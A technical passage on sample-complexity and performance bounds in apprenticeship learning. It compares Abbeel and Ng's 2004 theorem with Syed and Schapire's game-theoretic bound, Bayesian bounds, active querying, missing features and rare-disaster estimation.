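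At most two regions could behave like that, since the agent is in exactly one region at a time. The 2004 proof nevertheless allows for large errors in all 64 features at once when it passes from the maximum norm to the 2-norm. Sixty-four variances of 1/4 add up to 16, but the variances of the normalised features in the grid world always add up to less than 1.

A better bound treats each trajectory as one vector. Let

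x⁽ⁱ⁾ = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ⁽ⁱ⁾)

be the normalised feature sums of trajectory i. Since φ always has a single entry equal to 1, the entries of x⁽ⁱ⁾ are non-negative and add up to 1, and its length, ‖x⁽ⁱ⁾‖₂, is therefore at most 1. Write x̄ for the average over m trajectories and x∗ for its expectation. The expected squared error is

E‖x̄ − x∗‖₂² = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ E[(x⁽ⁱ⁾ − x∗)·(x⁽ʲ⁾ − x∗)] = (1/m) E‖x⁽¹⁾ − x∗‖₂² ≤ 1/m

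The terms with i ≠ j vanish because the trajectories are independent. The last step holds because E‖x⁽¹⁾ − x∗‖₂² equals E‖x⁽¹⁾‖₂² − ‖x∗‖₂², which is at most 1. The expected error is therefore at most 1/√m, regardless of the number of features.

This covers only the average case. To get a guarantee with probability 1−δ, one also has to bound how far the error can rise above its expectation. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to other functions of independent draws, does this. If replacing one of the m draws changes a function by at most c, the chance that the function exceeds its expectation by t or more is at most exp(−2t²/(mc²)). Two vectors of length at most 1 are at most 2 apart, so replacing one trajectory moves x̄ by at most 2/m. The probability is then at most exp(−mt²/2), which equals δ when t = √(2 ln(1/δ)/m). Adding the two parts gives, with probability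 at least 1−δ,

‖x̄ − x∗‖₂ ≤ (1 + √(2 ln(1/δ)))/√m

*High-Dimensional Non-Linear Variable Selection through Hierarchical Kernel Learning* (2009) proves the inequality in this way, and *Efficient and principled score estimation with Nyström kernel exponential families* (2017) states it for vectors of any bounded length. For an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence it requires

m ≥ (1 + 2.4477)²/0.05²,

which rounds up to 4,755 trajectories. If the search comes within another 0.05 of the estimate, the total normalised error is at most 0.1. The 2004 theorem needs 100,452 trajectories for the same guarantee, 21 times as many.

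The constant can be even smaller, because two vectors whose non-negative entries add up to 1 are at most √2 apart. *ℓ_p Testing and Learning of Discrete Distributions* (2014) uses this fact to estimate probabilities. Replacing 2/m with √2/m lowers the required number of demonstrations to 2,983.

The method helps less with a single drive. If at most one of the simulator's lane features and one of its distance features are active at a time, the normalised vector can have length √2, and the same argument bounds the estimation error from one drive by 3.9. That is lower than the theorem's share for estimation, which is about 6.9 (half of 13.9), but both are far above 1.

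Thousands of trajectories are still many more than the few that sufficed in the grid world. One reason is that an expert's runs may resemble one another. *Regularized least squares learning with heavy-tailed noise is minimax optimal* (2025) states a version of Bennett's inequality whose main term depends on the total variance of the vectors. If 95% of runs stayed in one region and the rest in another, the total variance would be just under 0.1, and about 645 trajectories would be enough for an error of 0.05.

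In practice, the learner does not know the variance beforehand. *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (Maurer, 2009) gives bounds that use the sample variance instead, and later analyses of behaviour cloning also exploit low variance. The resulting guarantee depends on the recorded demonstrations and is tighter when the expert behaves consistently.

The bound is also higher than experiments need because the theorem has to hold for every reward within the limit on the weights, including one that puts all its weight on the worst-estimated feature. Abbeel and Ng's grid worlds had random, non-negative rewards in a few regions, and the expert went where the rewards were, so even one trajectory is likely to lead to such a region. A learner that then spends all its time there may lose little value, even though its estimate of the expert's feature expectations is poor.

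### Bounds that use a prior and a model of the expert

Brown and Niekum make this kind of reasoning explicit. They start from a prior distribution over rewards that is uniform over all weight vectors whose entries' absolute values add up to 1. They also assume that the expert follows a softmax rule, choosing action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(c·Q∗(s, a)), where Q∗(s, a) is the expected return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. The parameter c represents confidence in the expert. At c = 0 the expert acts at random, and as c grows the expert approaches optimal behaviour.

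Bayes' rule combines the prior with this likelihood into a posterior, the distribution over rewards after seeing the demonstrations. To bound the value that a policy loses compared with the optimal policy, Brown and Niekum take three steps:

1. Draw rewards from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits likely rewards more often. Their grid experiments used 10,000 steps, dropped the first 100 and kept every twentieth, which leaves 495 rewards.
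2. For each reward, compute the policy's loss against the best policy for that reward.
3. Sort the losses and read off a high one. For the 95% quantile, this would be the 471st of 495. Their formula selects the 478th, to allow with 95% confidence for the limited number of draws.

The experiments tested the bound on 200 random 9 × 9 grids with eight features and γ = 0.9, using policies from the projection algorithm. For comparison, they used a later Hoeffding-type bound by Syed and Schapire, which also applies to that algorithm.

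| Bound on the value lost | 1 demonstration | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, 95% quantile | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Bayesian, 99% quantile | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Hoeffding-type | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 |

The 95% bound held in 98% of the grids, and the other two bounds held in all of them. Brown and Niekum calculate that the Hoeffding-type bound needs 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94, but the formula they print, with their stated parameters, gives about 11,800. For one demonstration, the formula gives a bound of about 102. By either calculation, the Hoeffding-type bound from one demonstration is at least ten times the largest possible return, which is 10 in these grids.

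The Bayesian bound can be so much tighter partly because it uses every recorded choice. Brown and Niekum show this with one 100-step demonstration of safe driving, in which the car changes lanes at random and avoids all collisions. They rank three policies by an upper bound on each policy's loss. One policy drives safely but prefers the right lane, one ignores other cars, and one tries to hit them.

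A bound based on the largest difference in feature expectations ranks the safe policy last, at 5.51, behind the policy that aims at cars, at 4.11. The safe policy differs from the demonstration mainly in its choice of lane, and a reward that depends only on the lane would penalise it heavily. The Bayesian bound ranks the three policies correctly, at 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44. A driver who didn't care about collisions would be unlikely to avoid cars repeatedly, so the posterior gives little weight to rewards that ignore collisions.

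However, the bound is only as reliable as the prior and the model of the expert, whose parameter c has no counterpart in Hoeffding's inequality. When Brown and Niekum's simulated expert took a random action 20% of the time, values of c above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds, but with c = 50 the bound often fell below the true loss. At that value, the model assumes that an action worth 0.1 less than the best one is about 148 times less likely than the best one. If the expert takes the worse action by mistake, the posterior shifts towards rewards that make the mistake look correct.

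The two guarantees also use probability differently. In the 2004 theorem, δ is the chance of recording an unrepresentative set of demonstrations, whatever the true reward is. The Bayesian probability is about the true reward, given the demonstrations already recorded. A team that has finished recording needs this second probability, which the theorem can't provide, but has reason to believe it only if it accepts the prior and the softmax rule.

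Trinh and colleagues use the Bayesian bound as a stopping rule, so the robot keeps asking for demonstrations until the bound falls below a chosen threshold. If its assumptions are correct, a posterior remains valid when checked after every demonstration, whereas a Hoeffding bound for a fixed m would need a correction for repeated checks.

In a study with 11 participants and a threshold of 0.3, the robot stopped after seeing actions in 22% of the states in a grid world and 25% of those in a driving task. Each demonstration was a single action, so these percentages can't be compared with numbers of trajectories. Between 8% and 14% of the participants' demonstrations were suboptimal. In simulation, the robot stopped too early in fewer than 5% of cases as long as fewer than about a fifth of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

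### Choosing which demonstrations to request

The learner can save more of the expert's time by choosing which situations to ask about. Trinh and colleagues let their robot ask about the state with the highest bound on the loss, which reduced the number of states it needed by about 13%. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a selection rule with a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, which means that the policy's value is within ε of the optimal value with posterior probability at least 1−δ. Because the policy is compared with the optimal policy rather than the expert's, the learner may have to outperform an expert who makes mistakes.

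Bajgar and colleagues show why a learner can fail to find the best action if it asks wherever it expects the answer to reveal most about its policy's total loss. Suppose one action returns 0, and of two others, one returns +50 and the other −100, but the learner does not know which is which. It sensibly takes the action that returns 0. Its loss is then 50 in either case, so asking would reveal nothing about the loss, and the learner never asks which action returns +50.

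In each state, their rule compares the learner's action with each alternative separately. The alternative may be no better, better by less than ε(1−γ), or better by at least that much. The learner requests a demonstration from the state where it expects to gain the most information about these classifications. In the example, the learner does not know which alternative is better by 50, so asking the expert is worthwhile.

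The proof that the process ends works by counting information:

1. If no policy meets the PAC condition yet, then in some state the learner's action has a probability of at least δ/|S| of being worse than the best one by at least ε(1−γ), where |S| is the number of states.
2. The learner always takes the action most likely to be optimal, so this action also has a fair chance of being right. A softmax expert would behave differently in the two cases, and one observation therefore yields at least a certain minimum of information in expectation.
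3. The initial uncertainty is finite, so the learner can only gain that minimum a limited number of times.

With |A| actions and a softmax parameter β, which plays the role of c, the expected number of queries is at most

4 ln(3) |A|³ (|A|−1)⁴ |S|² / (δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))²)

Unlike the 2004 bound, this bound grows with the square of the number of states. For a 10 × 10 grid with five actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it is about nine trillion queries. In the experiment with these settings and two possible start states, a variant of the rule that weights states by how often the learner visits them met the PAC condition after about 50 queries.

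Bajgar and colleagues do not claim that their bound is tight. They value it mainly as proof that their learner cannot get stuck, as it could under an earlier rule. That rule requested demonstrations from states where the expert's action was hard to predict. In a grid with a "jail" that no action can leave, all actions in the jail are equally good, so the expert's choice there stays unpredictable, and the learner kept requesting demonstrations from the jail forever. With the new rule, the learner found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 versions of that grid. On an 8 × 8 grid where runs could start anywhere, however, the new rule only matched an older method that requests a demonstration from the state with the highest bound on the loss.

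The learner also needs the transition probabilities, a prior over rewards and the value of β. In the random grids, the rewards came from the learner's own prior, and the simulated expert followed the softmax rule with the β that the learner assumed. A human expert's β would have to be estimated, and Brown and Niekum's result with c = 50 shows that an overestimate can make a bound too optimistic.

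## Bounds from 2007 on that grow only with the logarithm of the number of features

The Bayesian bounds need fewer demonstrations than the 2004 theorem because they assume more about the reward and the expert. In 2007, Syed and Schapire lowered the number of demonstrations using only Hoeffding's inequality. The number of features, k, appears only inside a logarithm in their bound. They also replaced the search for a matching policy with a game whose solution can outperform the expert.

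### A game between a policy and a reward

In a zero-sum game, one player gains exactly what the other loses. Here the learner picks a mixed policy ψ, and an adversary picks the reward weights w. The learner gains w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E, its lead over the expert under those weights. The adversary is only a device for handling the unknown reward, since a policy's lead under the true weights is at least as large as its lead under the worst ones.

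Syed and Schapire let features range from −1 to 1 and require weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. The designer therefore has to know whether each feature is good or bad. Tailgating is bad, so in the highway example the second feature becomes −1 when the car tailgates and 0 otherwise, and the driver's weights become (0.6, 0.4).

The value of the game is the largest lead that the learner can secure whatever the weights are:

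v∗ = max_ψ min_w [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E]

The value of the game is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value stays the same if the adversary chooses first. The learner then knows the reward and can choose a deterministic policy that is optimal for it, which does at least as well as the expert.

For any given policy, the worst-case weights are all on the feature where the learner's lead over the expert is smallest. So v∗ is positive exactly when some mixed policy beats the expert on every feature. Suppose a third highway policy overtakes only when the car starts out stuck behind another, and has discounted sums of 1.35 for the right lane and 0.5 for tailgating. A mixed policy that follows this one in four runs out of five, and the always-overtaking policy in the other, has sums of 1.28 and 0.46. The expert has 1.25 and 0.5, so the mixed policy is better by 0.03 on the right lane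 and 0.04 on tailgating, and v∗ is at least 0.03.

Under the driver's weights, the mixture is worth 0.584 and the expert's driving 0.55. Always keeping right would be worth 0.62, but it involves more tailgating than the expert's driving, so it would be worth less than the expert's driving if the reward depended only on tailgating. The game favours a policy that is safe under every admissible reward, even when another policy is better under the true one.

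### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

One could write the game as a matrix with a row for each feature and a column for each deterministic policy, and solve it by linear programming. The grid world would need 4¹⁶³⁸⁴ columns. Syed and Schapire instead adapted an algorithm that Freund and Schapire had designed for very large games:

1. Give every feature the same weight.
2. Find the best policy for the reward w·φ(s) and compute its feature expectations μ.
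3. For each feature i, rescale the policy's lead over the expert to a number between 0 and 1: gᵢ = ((1−γ)(μᵢ − μ̂_E,ᵢ) + 2)/4.
4. Multiply the weight of feature i by β to the power gᵢ, where β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k/T)). Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and go back to step 2.
5. After T rounds, return the mixed policy that picks each of the T policies with probability 1/T.

Since β is less than 1, the weight shrinks fastest on features where the policy exceeds the expert by the most. The next policy therefore has to do better on the features where earlier ones fell short of the expert.

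*Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning* gives a proof for average rewards that also works for discounted rewards. Suppose every entry of the estimate μ̂_E is within ε′ of its true value.

1. Replacing μ_E with μ̂_E changes the value of the game by at most ε′.
2. The value of the game with the estimate is at most the learner's average lead over the T rounds, because in each round the learner plays the best policy for the current weights.
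3. After enough rounds, the adversary's changing weights do almost as well for it as the best fixed weights would have done. The average lead is then at most ε′ above the mixed policy's lead under any fixed weights, including the true ones.
4. Replacing μ̂_E with μ_E again costs another ε′.

The learner's true lead over the expert is therefore at least v∗ − 3ε′.

### The guarantee and its error budget

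Syed and Schapire's Theorem 2 states that, with probability at least 1−δ,

V(learner) ≥ V(expert) + v∗ − ε

if the numbers of trajectories and rounds satisfy

m ≥ 2/(ε′(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ)  and  T ≥ 9 ln k/(2(ε′(1−γ))²)

The permitted error ε has to cover 3ε′ and four other sources of error:

| Part of ε | Source |
|---|---|
| 3ε′ | sampling error, counted twice, and the unfinished search |
| 2ε_H | cutting the recordings short |
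| ε_P | a planner that falls short of the best policy by up to ε_P |
| 2ε_F | errors in the learner's own feature expectations |
| 2ε_R/(1−γ) | representation error, which can recur at every step |

Cutting recordings short shifts μ̂_E, and this error counts twice because the proof uses μ̂_E twice. Errors in the learner's own feature expectations also count twice.

The usual example has 64 features, a normalised error of 0.1 and δ = 0.05. If all the other errors are zero, ε′(1−γ) is a third of 0.1, and the theorem requires 1,800 × ln(2,560), or 14,126 trajectories. The 2004 bound required 100,452.

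These numbers are not yet for the same problem, because Abbeel and Ng allowed weights of either sign. Syed and Schapire cover that case by giving the learner each feature, its negative and a constant feature of 0. An adversary can then penalise a feature by putting weight on its negative, and can put any unused weight on the constant feature when the absolute values of the weights add up to less than 1. Going from k = 64 to 2k + 1 = 129 features raises the requirement only to 15,388 trajectories, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of features.

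The other errors can matter more than the number of features. With γ = 0.99, the total allowed error is ε = 10. Recordings of 530 steps give ε_H = 0.5, which uses up 1 of this. A planner error of 0.5, an error of 0.25 in the feature expectations and a representation error of 0.005 together use up another 2. That leaves 7 for 3ε′, which doubles the number of trajectories to 31,404.

The search also becomes shorter. For 64 features, the formula for T gives 16,844 rounds, compared with 102,400 iterations in the Frank–Wolfe analysis of the projection algorithm. The constant in T may be too small, because the average-reward proof, applied to features between 0 and 1, requires 144 ln k/(ε(1−γ))² rounds, or 59,888. This discrepancy affects only computing time.

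*Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* attributes the faster search to the choice of norm. Multiplicative weights is a case of mirror descent, an optimisation method that can measure distances in a norm suited to the set it searches. According to the paper, methods of this kind always need on the order of 1/ε² rounds. The paper's own variant, which removes unhelpful policies from the mixture, multiplies the error by about exp(−(1−γ)²C²/(8k)) per iteration. Here C is the smallest distance between a face of the attainable set and any mixture of the corners outside that face. The formula gives a definite rate only if C is known, and the paper leaves open how to bound C from the decision process. In experiments with a 5 × 5 grid and a driving simulator, the variant approached the expert's feature expectations faster than the plain method did.

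### Why the factor k disappears

The factor k in the 2004 bound came from converting from the maximum norm to the 2-norm. Syed and Schapire skip that step, because the maximum norm alone bounds the error in value when the absolute values of the reward weights add up to at most 1. If every estimated feature expectation is off by 0.05, the error in value is at most 0.05, whether the reward spreads its weight over all 64 features or concentrates it on one. Each feature expectation therefore only has to be estimated as precisely as the value.

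In the example, this removes a factor of 64, but the requirement falls only by a factor of about 7 because two choices in the 2007 analysis raise it. Splitting ε into three parts instead of two multiplies the requirement by 9/4. Features between −1 and 1 have twice the range of features between 0 and 1, and Hoeffding's inequality squares the range, which multiplies the requirement by 4. The leading constant is therefore 18, where the 2004 bound has 2k, so the 2007 formula requires more demonstrations than the 2004 formula when there are fewer than nine features.

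A designer whose features lie between 0 and 1 can avoid the factor of 4 by using their actual range:

m ≥ 9/(2(ε(1−γ))²) · ln(2k/δ)

For 64 features, this gives 3,532 trajectories. This number is enough for weights of either sign, because a feature and its negative always have errors of the same size, so the union bound can count each pair once.

### Does the projection algorithm save as much?

Syed and Schapire wrote, citing a personal communication from Abbeel, that they believed this part of their analysis also applied to the projection algorithm, and they did not claim the smaller number of demonstrations as an advantage of their own algorithm. They gave no proof, and it is not obvious that the analysis does apply, because the projection algorithm measures its distance to the target in the 2-norm.

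If some policy attains the estimate μ̂_E, the argument carries over at once. The search ends within ε/2 of μ̂_E in the 2-norm, and no entry of a vector exceeds its 2-norm, so every entry is within ε/2 as well. If sampling also puts each entry of μ̂_E within ε/2 of μ_E, the value gap is at most ε. This requires

m ≥ 2/(ε(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

which is the 2004 formula without its factor of k. In the example it comes to 1,570 trajectories.

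Often, however, no policy attains the estimate. The projection algorithm then approaches q, the attainable point nearest to μ̂_E in the 2-norm, and the step from μ̂_E to q can enlarge the error in a single feature. Let d = q − μ_E, and suppose each entry of μ̂_E is off by at most τ. The attainable set is convex and contains μ_E, so the directions from q to μ̂_E and from q to μ_E form an angle of at least 90 degrees. It follows that

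‖d‖₂² ≤ (μ̂_E − μ_E)·d ≤ τ‖d‖₁

Let x be the largest absolute value of any entry of d. For each of the other k−1 entries, τ|dᵢ| − dᵢ² is at most τ²/4, so

x² − τx ≤ (k−1)τ²/4, and therefore x ≤ τ(1+√k)/2

With 64 features, the error in one feature can grow from τ to 4.5τ.

This can happen if a disturbance affects all features together. Suppose rain raises all 64 features equally, and the recordings contain too many rainy runs, so that every estimate is too high by τ. The learner can only choose how often to take one of two actions, and taking that action more often raises the first feature nine times as fast as each of the others. The projection algorithm minimizes the 2-norm distance to the estimate, and the nearest attainable point has the first feature too high by 4.5τ and the others by 0.5τ, because small improvements in 63 features outweigh a large error in one. With both signs of every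 feature, the game minimizes the maximum-norm distance instead, and its solution has the first feature too high by only 1.8τ.

The remark is therefore right when the estimate is attainable, and only partly right otherwise. In the worst case, the factor k in the 2004 bound falls only to (1+√k)²/4, and the example requires 31,784 trajectories, less than a third of the original number. After the search, a team can also compute a bound for its own case, because the value gap is at most τ plus the largest difference between the learned policy's feature expectations and the estimate.

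In the grid world, the projection algorithm does not need this argument, since the earlier bound on the 2-norm error already gives 4,755 trajectories.

### Learning from a bad expert

A learner that matches the expert's feature expectations can be neither much worse nor much better than the expert. Syed and Schapire's guarantee limits only how much worse the learner can be. To show the difference, they simulated a three-lane highway with three features: avoiding collisions, staying on the road and speed. Higher values were better for all three. One expert drove at top speed and did not care about collisions. The other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

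| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection, from the fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Multiplicative weights, from the fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection, from the bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Multiplicative weights, from the bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplicative weights, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

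The projection algorithm copied both experts exactly, including their collisions. It is designed to match the expert's feature expectations, and a policy with fewer or more collisions would match them less closely.

With the bad expert, a policy that drives at medium speed without accidents is better on all three features, so v∗ is positive and the theorem guarantees an improvement. With the fast expert, v∗ is zero, because the expert already drives at top speed and no policy can do better under a reward that depends only on speed. The multiplicative-weights learner still had fewer than half as many collisions, but the theorem did not guarantee this. Any policy that always drives at top speed and does no worse on the other two features would have solved the game equally well.

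In the last row, the learner had no demonstrations. Syed and Schapire set μ_E to zero, so the learner looked for the policy with the highest value under the worst admissible weights. It matched the learner that had watched the bad expert on every measure in the table. That learner's improvement over the bad expert therefore came from the designer's knowledge of which features are good, and the demonstrations made no visible difference.

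That knowledge also determines what counts as an improvement. If the bad expert wanted to hit cars, the true reward has a negative weight on avoiding collisions, which Theorem 2 excludes, and the careful driver fails by the expert's own standard. Syed and Schapire advise including both signs of a feature when the designer is unsure of its effect. If the designer does this for every feature, the guarantee applies to each reward and to its negative, v∗ becomes zero, and the learner copies the expert again.

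### Later versions of the estimation step

Four later analyses use a similar estimation step, and some bring back the factor of k. *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros, 2021) uses costs where the others use rewards. The table compares the sampling requirements for an estimation error of τ, with discounted returns multiplied by 1−γ. The last column evaluates each explicit formula for 64 features, τ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05.

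| Analysis | Limit on the weights | Norm of the error | Samples required | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | 1-norm at most 1 | 2-norm | k ln(2k/δ)/(2τ²) | 100,452 |
| Syed and Schapire | Non-negative, sum 1 | Maximum norm | 2 ln(2k/δ)/τ² | 6,279 |
| *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* | 2-norm at most 1 | 2-norm | 2k ln(2k/δ)/τ² | 401,806 |
| *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning* | Non-negative, sum 1 | Maximum norm | 2 ln(2k/δ)/τ² | 6,279 |
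| Kamoutsi and colleagues | Non-negative, sum 1 | Largest error in any cost | Order log²(1/δ)/τ² | – |
| *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* | 1-norm at most 1 | 2-norm | Order k/τ², up to logarithms | – |

The Frank–Wolfe paper needs four times as many samples as Abbeel and Ng because its version of Hoeffding's inequality assumes a range of 2. It keeps the factor of k because it limits only the 2-norm of the weights. A reward may therefore put a weight of 1/8 on each of 64 features, and errors of 0.05 in all of them can add up to 0.4. If all the features can be active at once, such a reward can also reach 8 per step, so an error of 0.4 is 5% of the largest return. Measured as a fraction of that return, the error no longer introduces a factor of k.

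The average-reward paper arrives at the same number of samples as Syed and Schapire, but there a sample is a single state, drawn from the distribution of states that the expert visits in the long run. To draw one without bias, the learner simulates the expert from every state until all the simulations have merged. This takes on the order of |S| times the mixing time, the number of steps after which the current state hardly depends on the starting state. In a grid of 16,384 cells, each of the 6,279 samples would need many thousands of the expert's decisions.

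Kamoutsi and colleagues summarise their error as O(log(1/δ)/√m) plus terms for the search and for function approximation. Their guarantee is one-sided, like Syed and Schapire's. With their scaling and non-negative weights, by Hoeffding's inequality, the number of demonstrations needed to estimate each cost within τ grows only with the logarithm of the number of cost features. They also describe their method's sample complexity as linear in the number of features. This is consistent with the logarithmic bound because the method also draws samples from a simulator.

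In *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning*, Ambainis and Lim first analyse a classical version of the 2004 algorithm. They assume that each feature vector has a 2-norm of at most 1, but then estimate vectors using a general result that contains a factor of k. Their assumption makes this factor unnecessary. It implies that the normalised feature sums have length at most 1, and the argument that gave 4,755 trajectories in the grid world requires nothing more.

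Their running-time analysis is stricter still, requiring all estimated feature expectations to be accurate to about (1−γ)²ε³. But the step that introduces this value needs that accuracy only from the solver that finds the reward weights. An error of ε in the feature expectations would be enough in that step, so the stricter requirement doesn't justify recording more demonstrations.

What the classical analysis adds is a planner that may miss the best policy by ε_RL. Ambainis and Lim state that the search ends after

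O( k/((1−γ)²(ε² − ε_RL)) · log( k/((1−γ)²ε²) ) )

iterations if ε_RL is at most ε². Syed and Schapire simply add the planner's error to ε, so a limit of ε² looks much more demanding. The difference comes from scaling. The projection algorithm plans for the weights μ̂_E − μ̄, whose length shrinks to about ε towards the end of the search. Rescaled to weights of length 1, a planning error of ε² becomes an error of ε.

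The proof needs a small repair. Its lemma on the progress of one iteration assumes that the squared distance to the target is at least 2ε_RL, so the theorem should require ε² ≥ 2ε_RL. The lemma also splits a square root into two terms, which is too crude. With k = 64, γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and ε_RL = 0.005, it then no longer shows that the distance shrinks at all. Keeping the terms under one root gives

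(new distance / old distance)² ≤ (k/(1−γ)² + ε_RL/2) / (k/(1−γ)² + ε² − ε_RL)

as long as the old distance is at least ε. The right-hand side is below 1 whenever ε² ≥ 2ε_RL, and the number of iterations stays within a constant factor of the 2004 bound.

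## What near-expert average performance leaves open

These bounds require different numbers of demonstrations, but they all limit the gap between the learner's value and the expert's under a reward that depends on the listed features. A learner can keep this gap small and still neglect something the designer left off the list, fail badly in a few runs, or take risks that the expert avoids. The reward it learns may also be quite different from the expert's.

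### Missing features

Suppose the true reward is not exactly linear in the features:

R∗(s) = w·φ(s) + e(s), with |e(s)| ≤ ε_R in every state

Here w·φ(s) is the best linear combination of the features, and ε_R is the representation error. Taking expected discounted sums for the expert and for the learner's policy π̃, and subtracting, gives

V(expert) − V(π̃) = w·(μ_E − μ(π̃)) + E_expert[Σₜ γᵗe(sₜ)] − E_π̃[Σₜ γᵗe(sₜ)]

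The theorems bound the first term. Each of the other two terms has an absolute value of at most ε_R(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε_R/(1−γ), so together they add at most 2ε_R/(1−γ) to the value gap. With γ = 0.99 and ε_R = 0.01, this is 2, or 2% of the largest return. More demonstrations do not reduce this bound. The worst case occurs when the expert spends all its time in states where e(s) = ε_R and the learner spends all its time in states where e(s) = −ε_R. An error that is the same in every state adds nothing to the gap, because the two terms cancel.

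A missing feature can make ε_R large. On the highway, suppose the driver also dislikes cutting in, or returning to the right lane just in front of another car. The true weights are 0.4 for the right lane, −0.2 for tailgating and −0.4 for cutting in, but the designer listed only the first two features. Two drivers overtake at the middle moment and return at the last. One leaves a safe gap, and the other cuts in on every run. Both have the listed feature expectations (1.0, 0.3), so a learner that matches one also matches the other. But the second driver's discounted sum for cutting in is 0.25, which at a weight of −0.4 lowers the return by 0.1.

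The general bound allows a larger loss in this example. The best weights for the two listed features put 0.2 on the right lane, halfway between the 0.4 a driver normally earns there and the 0 left after cutting in. So ε_R is 0.2, and 2ε_R/(1−γ) is 0.8. The bound assumes the two drivers differ at every moment, but these differ only at the last one.

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measure the problem differently. They describe what the learner observes by a matrix A, which turns the true features φ(s) into Aφ(s). If the learner merely lacks some features, A picks out the others. The learner cannot detect a mismatch v in feature expectations if Av = 0. The teaching risk is the most that such a mismatch of length 1 can cost:

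ρ(A; w∗) = max w∗·v over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖₂ ≤ 1

Haug and colleagues scale w∗ to length 1, so the teaching risk lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 if the learner observes everything the reward depends on, and 1 if it observes nothing relevant.

In their example, an agent moves left or right along a row of five cells with rewards −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, starting in a random cell. The learner has a single feature, which is 1 in the middle cell and 0 elsewhere. The best policy heads for the right end and then alternates between the last two cells, and its mirror image does the same on the left. Both policies cross the middle cell equally often and equally early, so they have the same feature expectations. With γ = 0.9, however, the best policy has a value of 6.2 and its mirror image −6.2. The teaching risk is 1, because the middle cell has a reward of 0.

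Demonstrating a worse policy can then be safer. If the teacher goes to the middle and alternates between the third and fourth cells, the demonstrated policy is worth only 2.1, but the only other deterministic policy that matches it is worth −2.1, much better than −6.2.

Haug and colleagues prove that a learner whose observed feature expectations are within ε of the teacher's has a value gap of less than

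ε/σ + ρ(A; w∗)·D

where D is the largest distance between two attainable vectors of feature expectations. The number σ is the smallest factor by which A rescales a vector perpendicular to all the undetectable ones, and it equals 1 if A only drops features. The proof splits the mismatch into a part the learner can detect and a perpendicular part it cannot. The detectable part has length at most ε/σ. The other part has length at most D and costs at most ρ per unit of length. For the five cells, with the rewards as listed, this bound is at most 22.4 and the bound from the representation error is 20. The actual gap between the two mirror-image policies is 12.4.

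As a remedy, they let the teacher add features as well as give demonstrations. In each round, the teacher picks from a fixed list the feature that lowers the teaching risk the most, and the learner runs the projection algorithm again. In the row of five cells, adding a feature for the last cell lowers the teaching risk from 1 to 0.77, and the learner can then distinguish the best policy from its mirror image.

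The experiments used 20 × 20 grids with 100 features, one for each block of four cells. The learner's performance varied less when the teaching risk was low. Performance was often good even when the risk was high, particularly with little discounting, because a learner that can identify one distant rewarding block can go there and stay. In 100 random grids with 70 teachable features, choosing features by teaching risk clearly beat choosing them at random. Choosing by teaching risk did slightly worse than a method that simulates the learner's training for every candidate feature, but that method takes much longer and requires the teacher to know the learner's algorithm.

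The teacher has to know w∗ to calculate the teaching risk, but Abbeel and Ng doubted they could state w∗ for their own driving. A teacher who knows w∗ could lower the risk to 0 by passing on the single feature w∗·φ(s). Haug and colleagues rule this out by letting the teacher choose features only from a fixed list, such as the sensors a manufacturer could install.

### Rare disasters

If a learner drives exactly like the expert in 99% of its runs and earns no reward in the rest, it gets 99% of the expert's expected return, so the normalised gap is at most 0.01. A guarantee with a normalised error of 0.1 permits a gap ten times as large. Lowering the permitted error to 0.01 multiplies the number of demonstrations required by 100. For 64 features, the number given by the most favourable of the earlier formulas rises from 1,570 to 156,956.

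Even with a feature for collisions, a learner can come close to the expert's average performance and still collide in every run. With γ = 0.99, a collision that lasts one step and happens 100 steps into the run adds 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37 to a sum that could reach 100. A learner that has one such collision in every run, and then drives on, differs from a collision-free expert by only 0.0037 on the normalised scale. Giving collisions more weight does not solve this, because the absolute weights can sum to at most 1. If a step in collision is a thousand times as bad as a step in the wrong lane, the weight on the lane is below 0.001. An error of 0.01 then exceeds the lane's largest possible contribution and still allows a collision in every run.

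The demonstrations also provide little direct evidence about rare events. If the expert has a disaster in a fraction p of runs, then m independent runs all go well with probability (1−p)ᵐ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ ln(20)/m ≈ 3/m

If the expert completes m drives without a disaster, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its disaster rate is below about 3/m. That bound is 1.4% after 220 drives and 0.03% after 10,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million drives. Even then, the bound applies only to the expert, and the learner may reach states that the expert avoids.

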